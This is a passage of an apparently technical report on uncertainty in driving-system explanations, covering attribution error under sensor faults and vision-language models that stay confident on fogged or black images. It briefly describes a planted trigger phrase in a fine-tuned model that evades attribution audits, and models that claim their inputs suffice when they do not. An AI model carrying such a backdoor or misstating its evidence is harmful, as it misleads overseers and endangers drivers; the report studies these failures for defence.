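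The measure does not show whether the main reason is in doubt. Contributions of 2.4 and 0.7 with the same errors have the same MUE of 0.066, because their squares also add up to 6.25. But the gap between them is 1.7, so "mainly because of a" would be wrong only 3% of the time instead of 29%. A warning about the main reason should therefore use the gap.

The methods responded to noise in the inputs in three ways:

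| Attribution method | Fuel economy | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Uncertainty grows with the noise, as the rule predicts | Same |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Uncertainty grows with the noise, as the rule predicts | Uncertainty stays high however small the noise |
| Saliency, Guided Backpropagation | Uncertainty stays at or near zero | Uncertainty stays high however small the noise |

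The zeros arise because saliency measures the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to each input. Chiaburu and colleagues used networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of flat facets, each with a constant gradient. A small error in a reading moves the input along a facet without changing the gradient, so J is zero.

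In the risk score, the gradient is 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b whatever the sensors read, so saliency would report those two numbers with no uncertainty even if the camera delivered pure noise. These numbers correctly describe the model's weights, but the driver cannot tell from them whether a or b was the main reason for braking this time. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the reading, so the reading's error carries over to the explanation. Occlusion replaces part of the input with a fixed value and measures how much the output changes, so its result also depends on the reading.

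On the digits, by contrast, explanations from the gradient-based methods varied just as much with tiny noise as with larger noise. This plateau disappeared when the team removed the ReLU. The gradient jumps at the edge between two facets, so an input on an edge can produce different explanations however small the noise is. LIME and KernelSHAP showed similar plateaus because they use random sampling themselves.

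When the noise was in the weights, the rule matched sampling for all five methods. That test covered only the final layer, and a gradient depends on those weights in a fairly simple way, so the result may not extend to deeper layers. The input noise was also simpler than real sensor degradation because it affected each pixel independently, whereas fog changes neighbouring pixels together and consistently lowers contrast. A designer could represent the correlation between pixels in the off-diagonal entries of Σ, but Σ would still leave out the average change.

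### Why frozen and offset sensors escape

Covariance measures scatter around an average, so a constant offset δ in the readings doesn't change the explanation's covariance, J Σ Jᵀ, as long as J stays the same. The offset does shift the explanation itself by J δ.

Suppose b's sensor has its normal standard deviation of 0.2 but reads 2 too low. A reading of 5 then means a true value near 7 and a contribution near 2.1, so b is really the main reason in about 80% of such cases. The calculated chance of a wrong reason is still 1 in 100,000.

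A frozen sensor can make an explanation look more reliable than a working sensor would. Suppose b freezes at 5 while its true value climbs to 9, where its contribution would be 2.7. If the software estimates Σ from the recent scatter of the readings, the estimated variance of b drops to zero, and the calculated chance of a wrong reason falls to about 1 in 3.5 million.

One remedy is to add a bound for the largest offset that the fault detector could miss. The gap between the contributions is 0.5. Three standard deviations of ordinary noise account for 0.35 of it, and the remaining 0.15 corresponds to an offset of 0.5 in b. If the detector reliably catches offsets larger than that, the system can safely display "mainly because of a". Otherwise it should mark or withhold that explanation. Satellite navigation uses the same reasoning to set a protection level for a position.

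Feature attributions can also mislead a technician who uses them to find the faulty sensor. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied this problem in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that underlies SHAP, credits each input with the average change it makes when added to every possible combination of the others. The researchers simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant to the second one only. As the constant grew, the probability that a Shapley test also flagged the first sensor as anomalous approached one.

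Blum and colleagues' anomaly score measures how improbable the readings are. When a fault makes two sensors that normally agree differ widely, the pair of readings is far less probable than the faulty reading alone, and the Shapley value gives the healthy sensor half of that difference in anomaly score. The healthy sensor is wrongly flagged because each sensor's Shapley value is tested against a fixed threshold. In their model, a large offset still gives the faulty sensor about twice the healthy one's value, so comparing the two would identify the faulty sensor. Scoring each sensor on its own reading avoided the problem, and Blum and colleagues prove that this simpler test is equivalent to the Shapley test for independent sensors.

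### A proof that testing predictions is not enough

All the calculations so far assume that engineers know how the model uses its inputs. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that thorough testing of a system's decisions does not guarantee that its reasons are sound. Their theorem covers every check that uses only the inputs, correct answers and model outputs from testing, including accuracy and calibration. Two models can have identical results on all such checks yet differ by any amount in how they respond to their inputs, and one can be far less accurate in use.

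The proof adds a dormant input, one that is zero throughout testing. Suppose the car also has such an input, a signal c that is 1 in heavy spray. A sound model ignores c and computes 0.5a + 0.3b, while a compromised model computes 0.5a + 0.3b − 4c. Both give the same score on every test drive, so no statistic from those drives can tell them apart. In heavy spray, the compromised model gives −0.5 where the sound model gives 3.5, so the car with the compromised model doesn't brake.

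Ignoring signs, the sound model's sensitivities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the compromised model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 4. Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as the similarity between a model's sensitivities and those of an approved reference, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The sound model scores 1 and the compromised model scores 0.14. In their own simulation, both models were 82.4% accurate in testing. When the dormant input became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and its fidelity was 0.19.

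For such a pair of models, an alarm based only on test predictions does no better than chance, because its recall equals its false alarm rate. This is still approximately true when the input is nearly dormant. When the team gave the input a standard deviation of 0.1 in testing, the two models' coverage (how often a model's set of possible answers contains the right one) differed by less than 0.005.

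### How far the proof reaches

The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but not how often real models contain a dormant input with a large weight. Shakhovska and colleagues state that they do not claim such inputs are typical. Still, the construction matches some plausible faults, such as a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress, or a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data.

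The theorem also does not cover monitors that watch live inputs. In the example, a range check would detect the first time that c left its tested value of 0, without anyone looking inside the model. Most of the fault detectors described earlier in this report are of this kind, so the theorem does not count against them. It applies to approval before use, where it matters to a carmaker that buys perception software without access to its internals. The paper suggests audits by the vendor or by a third party with access.

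An engineer needs access to the model to catch the dormant input in advance, but an ordinary explanation may still miss it. In a weighted sum, the Shapley contribution of c is its weight times the difference between c and its average. On every test drive, c and its average are both 0, so the contribution is −4 × (0 − 0) = 0. The engineer would have to inspect the weight or run the model with c active.

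An experiment in the paper confirms this. The team fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict which messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in part of the training data. When 20% of the examples in one class contained the phrase, adding it to a message produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Coverage on clean messages barely changed, and the attribution audit on those messages did not reveal the trigger.

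Fidelity in this paper also differs from faithfulness as defined at the start of this report. A faithful explanation of the compromised model would show that the model subtracts 4c. The theorem is therefore more about whether a model works as its engineers intended than about whether its explanations match its workings.

### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues apply the theorem in practice by proposing that a system has a competence envelope, the range of operating conditions in which both its predictions and its explanations meet a set standard. They consider stress from changes in the data over time, too little training data, corrupted data and limited computing resources. In the main experiments, a system is inside the envelope if its coverage is at least 0.88, against a target of 0.90, and its attributions have drifted from the reference by no more than 0.20 on the cosine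 scale.

The main tests used text instead of vehicle sensor data. One model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages about war would be forwarded most, and another predicted engagement with 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. For a Telegram model trained on 2,400 messages from January, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May. Attribution drift rose as training data shrank, from 0.13 with 4,000 messages to 0.33 with 300. The paper concludes that each check detects failures that the other misses.

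However, the attribution check in this test could not respond to changing data because it used only the model's weights, which stay the same after training. Its value was therefore identical in every month. A check of this kind on a car's software would likewise give the same result in fog as in sunshine. It can detect a badly trained or altered model, but detecting sensor degradation requires a check on the current readings.

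The attribution limit also failed to detect an attack. When the team planted a rare phrase in up to 80% of one class of training messages, the attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while coverage stayed near 0.90 and accuracy on similarly altered data improved. Attribution drift rose visibly, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the limit of 0.20.

The proposed monitor needs no correct answers, so it can run while the system is in use. The main text describes it as combining three signals, but the supplementary results use only the model's average uncertainty about new inputs. Over five time periods on each platform, ranking the periods by this uncertainty correlated with ranking them by actual error at 0.90 on Reddit and 0.60 on Telegram. Random orderings would reach 0.90 about once in 24 tries and 0.60 about once in six. On Telegram, the uncertainty peaked in March and then fell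 slightly, while the error rate kept rising, from 28% that month to 35% in May.

Declining to answer doubtful cases reduced errors, at a price:

| Share of cases answered | Telegram error rate | Reddit error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| 70% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 18.9% | 23.4% |

The 28% cut in errors that the paper highlights matches the Reddit result with half the cases left unanswered. A car cannot skip half of its braking decisions, but it could withhold half of its explanations and still act.

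The experiment closest to a sensor fault combined several input channels and disrupted one of them. The team weighted each channel either by its confidence score or by a measure that also reflected how far its live data had moved from normal. On video clips labelled for sentiment, the error rate with the language channel disrupted was 51.1% under confidence weighting and 43.1% under the live-data measure. Confidence weighting did no better than a plain average because the disrupted channel's confidence stayed high. The live-data measure did not help when the only good channel failed, and on undisturbed Reddit data it raised the error rate from 22.7% to 25.4%.

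A small case study shows how such a check could flag individual conclusions as unreliable. Satellite radar readings suggested war damage to ten of 17 bridges near Kyiv. For two of the ten, the data from before the fighting were too unreliable for a comparison, so the system would refer those two to an inspector and keep its conclusions about the other eight.

### Intervals on attributions

A more direct approach is to show each contribution with a margin of error, such as 1.5 ± 0.9. Many methods now produce such intervals, but most measure uncertainty from sources other than the sensors.

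Some techniques measure the error of the explanation method itself. LIME randomly varies the inputs around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that report how precisely this fit determines each input's contribution. The method in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) chooses the variations more efficiently and achieves narrower 90% intervals on credit and income data. With either method, more computing narrows the interval, but a better sensor does not. Because the risk score is exactly linear, either method would fit it almost perfectly and give b's contribution as 1.5 with almost no margin of error, even in fog.

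Narrow intervals are useful only if they contain the right value as often as they should. In a comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023), the intervals from Bayesian LIME contained the right value at most 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide.

Two other methods measure uncertainty from training and assume the current sensor readings are correct. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines how far the contributions could move if a chosen number of unknown examples were added to a decision tree's training data. *RoSHAP* (2026) studies the distribution of attribution scores across repeated samples of the data.

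Retraining can change the order of the contributions even when the sensors are perfect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and order every input. For two interchangeable inputs, retraining reverses the order half the time. The team found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging attributions over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but this method reports ties between interchangeable inputs instead of ranking them.

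The proof is about average importance over many cases, but the problem is relevant to any vehicle with redundant sensors. If a radar, a lidar and a stereo camera all measure the same gap, their readings are strongly related by design. Whether an attribution credits the radar or the lidar may depend on the random seed used in training. A statement such as "because the vehicle ahead is close" avoids the problem by treating the three sensors as one source.

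Some confidence intervals describe a population instead of a single explanation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives intervals for the average size of an input's contributions, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives them for a version of this measure that accounts for relations between inputs. An engineer could use these intervals to judge how much a camera matters across a million braking events, but not whether the camera was the reason for a particular one.

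*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute an interval for each data source that depends on the current input. The method trains a model on every combination of sources, measures how much each source reduces the error on a second set of data, and uses those results to estimate the likely range of that reduction for a new case. Its guarantee allows the mix of inputs to change but requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. Sensor faults and fog break that condition, because an image with no visible vehicle no longer means that the road is empty.

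There is still no agreed way to combine these sources of uncertainty. A principled framework for uncertainty from training is an open problem, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics. Sensor error would add to that uncertainty. Designers can still test whether an interval responds to the error that concerns them. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller and Chiaburu (2026) propose a test called conveyance for methods that trace a prediction's uncertainty back to its inputs. They increase the model's uncertainty by a controlled amount and check whether the attributions reflect it. The same idea works for sensors. If the standard deviation of b rises from 0.2 to 3, the margin on its contribution should grow from 0.06 to 0.9, and a method whose margin stays the same cannot support a warning about that sensor.

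## Why written explanations stay confident when cameras fail, and how to catch it

A feature attribution can carry a margin of error, such as 1.5 ± 0.9, but a sentence such as "Road ahead clear" expresses no uncertainty unless the system adds words of doubt. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, often leave those words out even when the camera image is nearly useless.

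### How the likeliest wording takes over

A vision-language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the image and the text so far, then picks the most likely piece or draws one at random according to the probabilities. A sharp image largely determines which words are probable. When the image is degraded, the probabilities depend more on which wordings were common in the training text. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) hypothesize that this explains why a driving model kept writing fluent reasons from badly degraded images, but they did not test this directly.

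Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of the effect:

odds(clear | image) = odds(clear) × P(image | clear) / P(image | vehicle)

Suppose the lane ahead was clear in 90% of the training scenes, so the odds that it is clear are 9 to 1 before the model receives an image. On a clear day, a picture of a vehicle might be 1,000 times more likely if a vehicle is there than if the lane is clear, which cuts the odds to 9 to 1,000. A picture of an empty road might raise them to 9,000 to 1. In thick fog, the image looks the same whether or not a vehicle is there, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and "Road ahead clear" is still the most likely sentence, with a probability of 90%.

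That 90% may be correct as an average over foggy roads, but a model that picks the most likely sentence writes the same words whether the figure is 90% or 99.99%.

### Answers from a black image

DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes, provided early evidence that models can answer without using the picture. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, put the questions to 12 models with clean images, 15 kinds of damaged images and completely black ones. On multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, where random guessing would score about 33%, the results were:

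| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well with no picture as with a good one. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, so a model could guess the movement from the text. This shows that these models made little use of even clear images. Accuracy alone could not have revealed this. Similarly, Shakhovska and colleagues proved that tests of predictions cannot certify explanations.

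The two lowest scores are well below chance. Those models probably selected no option in many cases, which is the right response to a black image even though it counts as an error here.

GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions when given black images. Another language model graded the answers and could not always tell an invented scene from a real one. People answered 93.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with clean images and did much worse with damaged ones, while most models' scores barely changed.

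These models are now old, and results for newer ones conflict. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that models rarely chose an "unknown" option, even when the image was extremely weak or absent. But in *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a group of newer models, including Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 46% to 71% of questions about degraded images, compared with 1% to 3% for clean ones.

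### Confidence as the view gets worse

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with up to about 10 billion parameters. The researchers added glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears to images from four sets of driving questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, accuracy changed by at most about two points, perhaps because the models can answer many of them from general driving knowledge.

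The damage was larger on questions about objects, counts and directions. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence is the sum of the two, about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. On that assumption, its confidence did not fall even though it lost almost a third of its correct answers, and Gemma4-E4B's stayed at about 93% while its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 29.8%.

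Average confidence also doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues measured this as the probability that a correct answer has a better certainty score than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B became slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated, but this probability fell from 61.6% to 54.9%. For Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model whose written explanations often didn't match its plans, it was only 51.7% with clean images.

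Mammen and colleagues also tried to improve the answers with a method that emphasises the parts of an image the model attends to. In fog, it raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on the theory questions by 7.8 points, but the model's confidence became less reliable on all three measures. Results for other models and questions were mixed.

Vision-language models (VLMs) can stay confident in fog too thick for them to identify objects. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small models to identify an object inside a red box. They measured fog by visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres, accuracy was at chance, but four of the five models still gave their answers an average probability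 of 0.68 to 0.84.

The Bayes calculation cannot fully explain those numbers. Each question had four options, and always guessing the most common object would be right 29% of the time, so a model that fell back on the true frequencies would have been far less confident than these models were.

These distances depend on the scene, because only the ratio of distance to visibility matters in the fog formula. The middle distance in a typical photograph was about 14 metres. In the fog described earlier, which leaves 5% of contrast at 50 metres, visibility is 65 metres, so a vehicle 60 metres ahead is at about the ratio where the models started to fail. A standard set of fog images used in many robustness tests corresponds to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres in these photographs. It reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5 points, so a model can pass such a test without being exposed to the conditions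 in which its confidence becomes misleading.

### Doubt that stays inside the model

One can measure a model's confidence by asking it to state a number in its answer or by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two methods on 100 food photographs, each shown clean and with 18 kinds of damage. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition and was of little use for finding errors. Its word probabilities had a better than 90% chance of separating a right answer from a wrong one in most conditions.

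In severe darkness, the model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its word probabilities by 0.06, so neither was a reliable sign of failure. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality separately before the picture reaches the model.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) presents 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one small change, such as hiding an object, makes the outcome impossible to determine. Sixteen models seldom declined to answer the impossible versions. But a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could often tell the two versions apart, scoring up to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers could also make a model abstain, or stop it from abstaining, by adjusting that activity in one layer.

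So likely wording probably takes over in more than one way. In the physics videos, the model's internal state contained doubt that did not appear in the text. In the very dark photographs, even the word probabilities showed little sign of trouble. A monitor that reads a model's internal state could help in the first case, but the second calls for a check on the image itself.

### Ten models asked what they were missing

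A model could also report directly that it lacks an input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested such reports in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld one of two inputs and asked each model for its answer, the answer it would give if the missing input came back, and whether its current input was sufficient. Then they ran the model with both inputs and compared the results.

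In the film task, the model had to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. Two mathematical tasks gave each problem as both text and a picture. The driving task had 55 questions and split a scene's six camera views into two sets of three. The table shows medians over 20 combinations of model and withheld input.

| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed | Changed answers flagged "insufficient" |
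|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Function parity | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Network flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Across all four tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations and did not change at all in the other two. Javadov and colleagues define a silent sufficiency failure as a case where a model labels its input sufficient but changes its answer once the missing input is restored. In the median combination, these failures made up 86.1% of the changed answers about films and 41.4% of those about driving.

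When a model did flag its input as insufficient, it was usually right. The answer then changed in a median of 77.6% of film cases and 100% of driving cases. Such a flag would therefore be worth heeding in a car, but its absence would not show that the input was sufficient.

The driving result rests on little data. If 29% of 55 answers change, that is 16 answers, of which a typical model flagged about nine. The 95% interval for the true share flagged runs from about 33% to 77%, and results for individual combinations ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers call this task a targeted probe. The models missed many of these cases even though the prompts named the withheld cameras.

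The team partly addressed some other weaknesses in the test. They had told models in the prompt that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that hint, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models tested, but actual changes still exceeded predictions in 52 of 64 combinations with reworded prompts. Asking for a self-report can also change the answer, but when the team used the same style of prompt on both sides of the comparison, the actual change on films was still at least 60.6%. A changed answer is not necessarily a better one, although in the driving task accuracy was a median of 27.9 points higher with the cameras that held the evidence than with the other set.

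The models were better at identifying where their evidence was. Given all six views, each model predicted the answer it would give from each set of cameras alone. When those predictions pointed to one set, it was the correct one 97.3% of the time. Rerunning the model on each set alone identified the correct set less often, in 86.9% of such cases. A statement such as "based on the front cameras" may therefore be more trustworthy than a claim that those cameras are enough. These results apply to missing inputs, and Javadov and colleagues did not test partly damaged ones.

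### Nearly 2,000 drives with degraded images

*Lost in Fog* covers that case. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA ran the company's driving model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, once with clean images and once under each of eight degradations: four levels of random pixel noise, darkening, brightening, and two densities of fog. Light fog corresponded to visibility of about 500 metres and heavy fog to about 100, so even the heavy fog was thinner than the fog in the motorway example.

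The written reason changed in 17% of scenes in light fog and in 53% under the heaviest noise. Any difference in wording counted as a change, but 98.9% of the changed reasons had a different action or object, so few were harmless paraphrases. In one scene the model first wrote "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead". With degraded images it lost the vehicle and wrote that no critical agent needed attention.

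The wording was no more cautious when the images were degraded, and phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" appeared in both conditions. This observation covers only the text, since the paper does not report the model's probabilities for the words.

### A changed explanation as an alarm

If bad images change the reason, the change could serve as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated every changed reason as an alarm and counted a planned path as unsafe if it deviated by more than 5 metres from the path planned with clean images. Recall is the share of unsafe paths that set off the alarm, the false alarm rate is the share of safe paths that set it off, and precision is the share of alarms set off by unsafe paths.

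| Condition | Reasons changed | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 81.9% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 84.1% |
| Dark | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 84.2% |
| Bright | 31.9% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 79.1% |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 81.8% |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 83.4% |
| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 83.8% |
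| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 84.9% |

The alarm works best under mild degradation. In the heaviest noise, it misses over a third of the unsafe paths and goes off for more than a quarter of the safe ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, stays steady only because unsafe paths become so common. At noise level 70, 70.6% of the paths count as unsafe, so an alarm raised at random would be right 70.6% of the time, while the real one is right 84.9% of the time. In light fog, the figures are 18.1% and 81.9%, a far larger gain. Precision would be lower on an ordinary drive, where faults are rare.

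The size of the deviations also needs care. When the reason changed, the average deviation was 21.8 metres, against 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Yet the average distance from the route the car really drove rose by only 0.30 metres under the heaviest noise, from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The likely explanation is in the formula, which defines the deviation as

‖T_clean − T_degraded‖ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

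where each d is the distance between the two paths at one of 64 waypoints. If all 64 distances were equal, the result would be eight times that distance. So 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres per waypoint, 4.1 metres to 0.5 metres, and the 5-metre limit for an unsafe path to 0.6 metres.

Given the reported errors, the deviation can't be an average distance per waypoint. It comes to 10.2 metres over all the degraded runs, but the clean paths lay 2.0 metres from the real route on average and the degraded ones 2.1 metres, so the two sets of paths can't be more than 4.1 metres apart on average. The paper describes deviations over 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, which doesn't follow if the deviation isn't a per-waypoint average. A gap of 2.7 metres is still serious if it is sideways, since a lane may be 3.5 metres wide. If it lies along the road, a car at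 25 metres per second covers it in about a tenth of a second.

The link between reason and path is also only a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. As with AutoVLA, both may share an earlier cause. A change in the reason can still be a useful alarm, but the alarm can fail when one changes without the other. Under the heaviest noise, even paths whose reasons stayed the same deviated by 8.6 metres, or about 1.1 metres per waypoint.

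The alarm's main limitation is that it must compare each degraded image with a clean image of the same moment, which a car in fog does not have.

### Comparing explanations over time

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing each explanation with those from the preceding frames. If it suddenly changes from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "the road is clear" and nothing in the scene explains the change, the camera may have lost the vehicle. They did not test this method, and their results suggest several difficulties with it.

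A system that checks whether successive explanations agree must decide how strictly to compare them. Noise at level 10, which represents ordinary camera-chip noise, changed 18% of the reasons but raised the average path error by only 0.01 metres. If successive frames differed as often, a car that produced one reason per second would raise an alarm about every six seconds. A looser comparison of meaning would ignore small changes, but it might also miss a dangerous one. The standard similarity measure that the team tried gave "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" a score above 0.85 out of 1. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that driving models can give different answers to nearly identical prompts, which is another source of false alarms.

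Comparing explanations over time also detects only the moment they change. Once fog has hidden the vehicle, the model may write "road ahead clear" for every later frame, and the comparison will find no inconsistency. If the fog was already there when the vehicle came into range, the explanations may never change at all. The test software also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame, while the driver in the fog has only five seconds.

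### Comparing the explanation with the path

One check tests whether the planned path carries out the stated manoeuvre, and it needs neither a clean image nor earlier frames. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulated versions of real scenes. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, 43 of which relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane.

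They then used the 100 reliable reasons to test automatic monitors. A language model received the stated manoeuvre and the planned path and judged whether they matched. The best version also received the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend no longer looked like a lane change. It caught 21 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Of the paths that contradicted their reasons, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched.

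This monitor would not help the driver in the fog, because the car's explanation, "Road ahead clear", agrees with its plan to hold its speed. Yu and colleagues tested the monitors only on reasons that people had already judged reliable, whereas sensor failure mostly produces unreliable ones.

### Removing an input or adding a sensor

When fog obscures the camera's view, a car's software could check whether the model's explanation depends on the image by running the model again with a black image and comparing the two explanations, as DriveBench did for whole sets of questions. If "road ahead clear" appears both times, the camera may have contributed nothing to it.

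This check can flag a correct explanation, because the most likely sentence from a black image may also be true. On an empty road in sunshine, the model may write "road ahead clear" whether it gets the camera image or a black one. Comparing the sentence's probability in the two runs would be more informative. In the Bayes example, a clear view of an empty road raises the probability from 90% to 99.99%, while fog leaves it at 90%. None of the studies here tested this on a moving car, and the second run would take extra time.

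Radar and lidar can supply some of the information the camera lost. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings from fog, rain, sleet and snow, and turned the radar and lidar data into overhead pictures that a vision-language model could take in. Adding both to the camera image raised three models' scores on questions about where things were by 4.5, 1.8 and 0.7 points. The gains were modest, perhaps because the models had little training on such pictures.

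The models were also poor at classifying what each sensor could detect. GPT-5 correctly labeled objects as fully, partly or not observable by a given sensor 43.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 54.5% of the time. Yet they chose the recommended cautious action in 92.2% and 99.8% of cases, respectively. A model can evidently pick "slow down" in bad weather without identifying what the weather hides, so its stated reason may be wrong even when its action is sensible.

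### Giving the model data about its sensors

A system could instead tell the language model which sensors are failing. In an early test of this in DriveBench, Xie and colleagues named the kind of damage in the question. The models' answers then expressed more doubt, for example that a crashed camera made it impossible to determine an object's movement. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by 4 to 14 points.

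Part of that fall may be an improvement, since even justified refusals count as wrong answers. But GPT-4o also lost 8.7 points when the question mentioned a bright image, which usually leaves much of the scene visible. The published scores don't separate justified refusals from needless ones. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed its answers. When asked, it identified the type of bad weather in over 60% of images, but it still answered "going ahead" to driving questions.

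Recognising image damage is now easier for automated systems than answering questions about driving. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which the top three teams' systems correctly named the type of image damage in 99% to 100% of cases, but scored between 57% and 60% overall on the driving questions. A system could first identify the damage, then include that result in the prompt for the explanation.

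Other sensors may hold evidence that the language model never receives. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes simulated robots that fail to pick up or place objects for known reasons. A small classifier tries to identify the reason from forces, the gripper's opening and the state of the joints, and the team checks that it isn't exploiting accidental clues. The classifier's accuracy then gives a minimum for how much those sensors reveal about the failure. An engineer could use the same procedure to decide which sensor data to pass to the model that writes the explanations.

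The health signal can bypass the language model. As Ferdous recommends, a separate program can check the image first and withdraw the model's "Road ahead clear" if the view is too poor. At present this is the safer design for severe degradation, because it doesn't depend on a model's ability to express doubt. It still needs a working fog detector, and it would miss a false sentence written from a good image.

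### Training models to hedge

Training can reward confident guesses. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I cannot tell" both earn nothing. A model with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so training pushes it to guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing with a probability p of being right earns

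p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model abstain whenever it is less than 90% sure, a wrong answer would have to cost nine points.

*HumblePRM* (2026) tests a related approach, in which a second model scores the steps of an answer and checks separately whether the description fits the image and whether the expressed confidence fits the evidence. Training Qwen 3.5 2B this way made it abstain considerably more often on ambiguous images, while its accuracy on clear ones stayed roughly the same. The stable accuracy matters because a model could avoid every false statement by never answering. The images were not from failing car cameras, so the effect on driving explanations is unknown.

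Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real bad weather. Before this training, the model correctly judged what a sensor could see in 34.8% of fog cases. Its score rose to 53.5% after training on normal weather, and to 65.8% after further training on fog, snow, sleet and rain. In snow, the second stage raised the score from 37.1% to 63.5%. The trained model still misjudges about a third of the fog cases, and it was tested on multiple-choice questions, which are easier than including the information unprompted in a sentence.

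Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 explanations from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the driving paths often improved while the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

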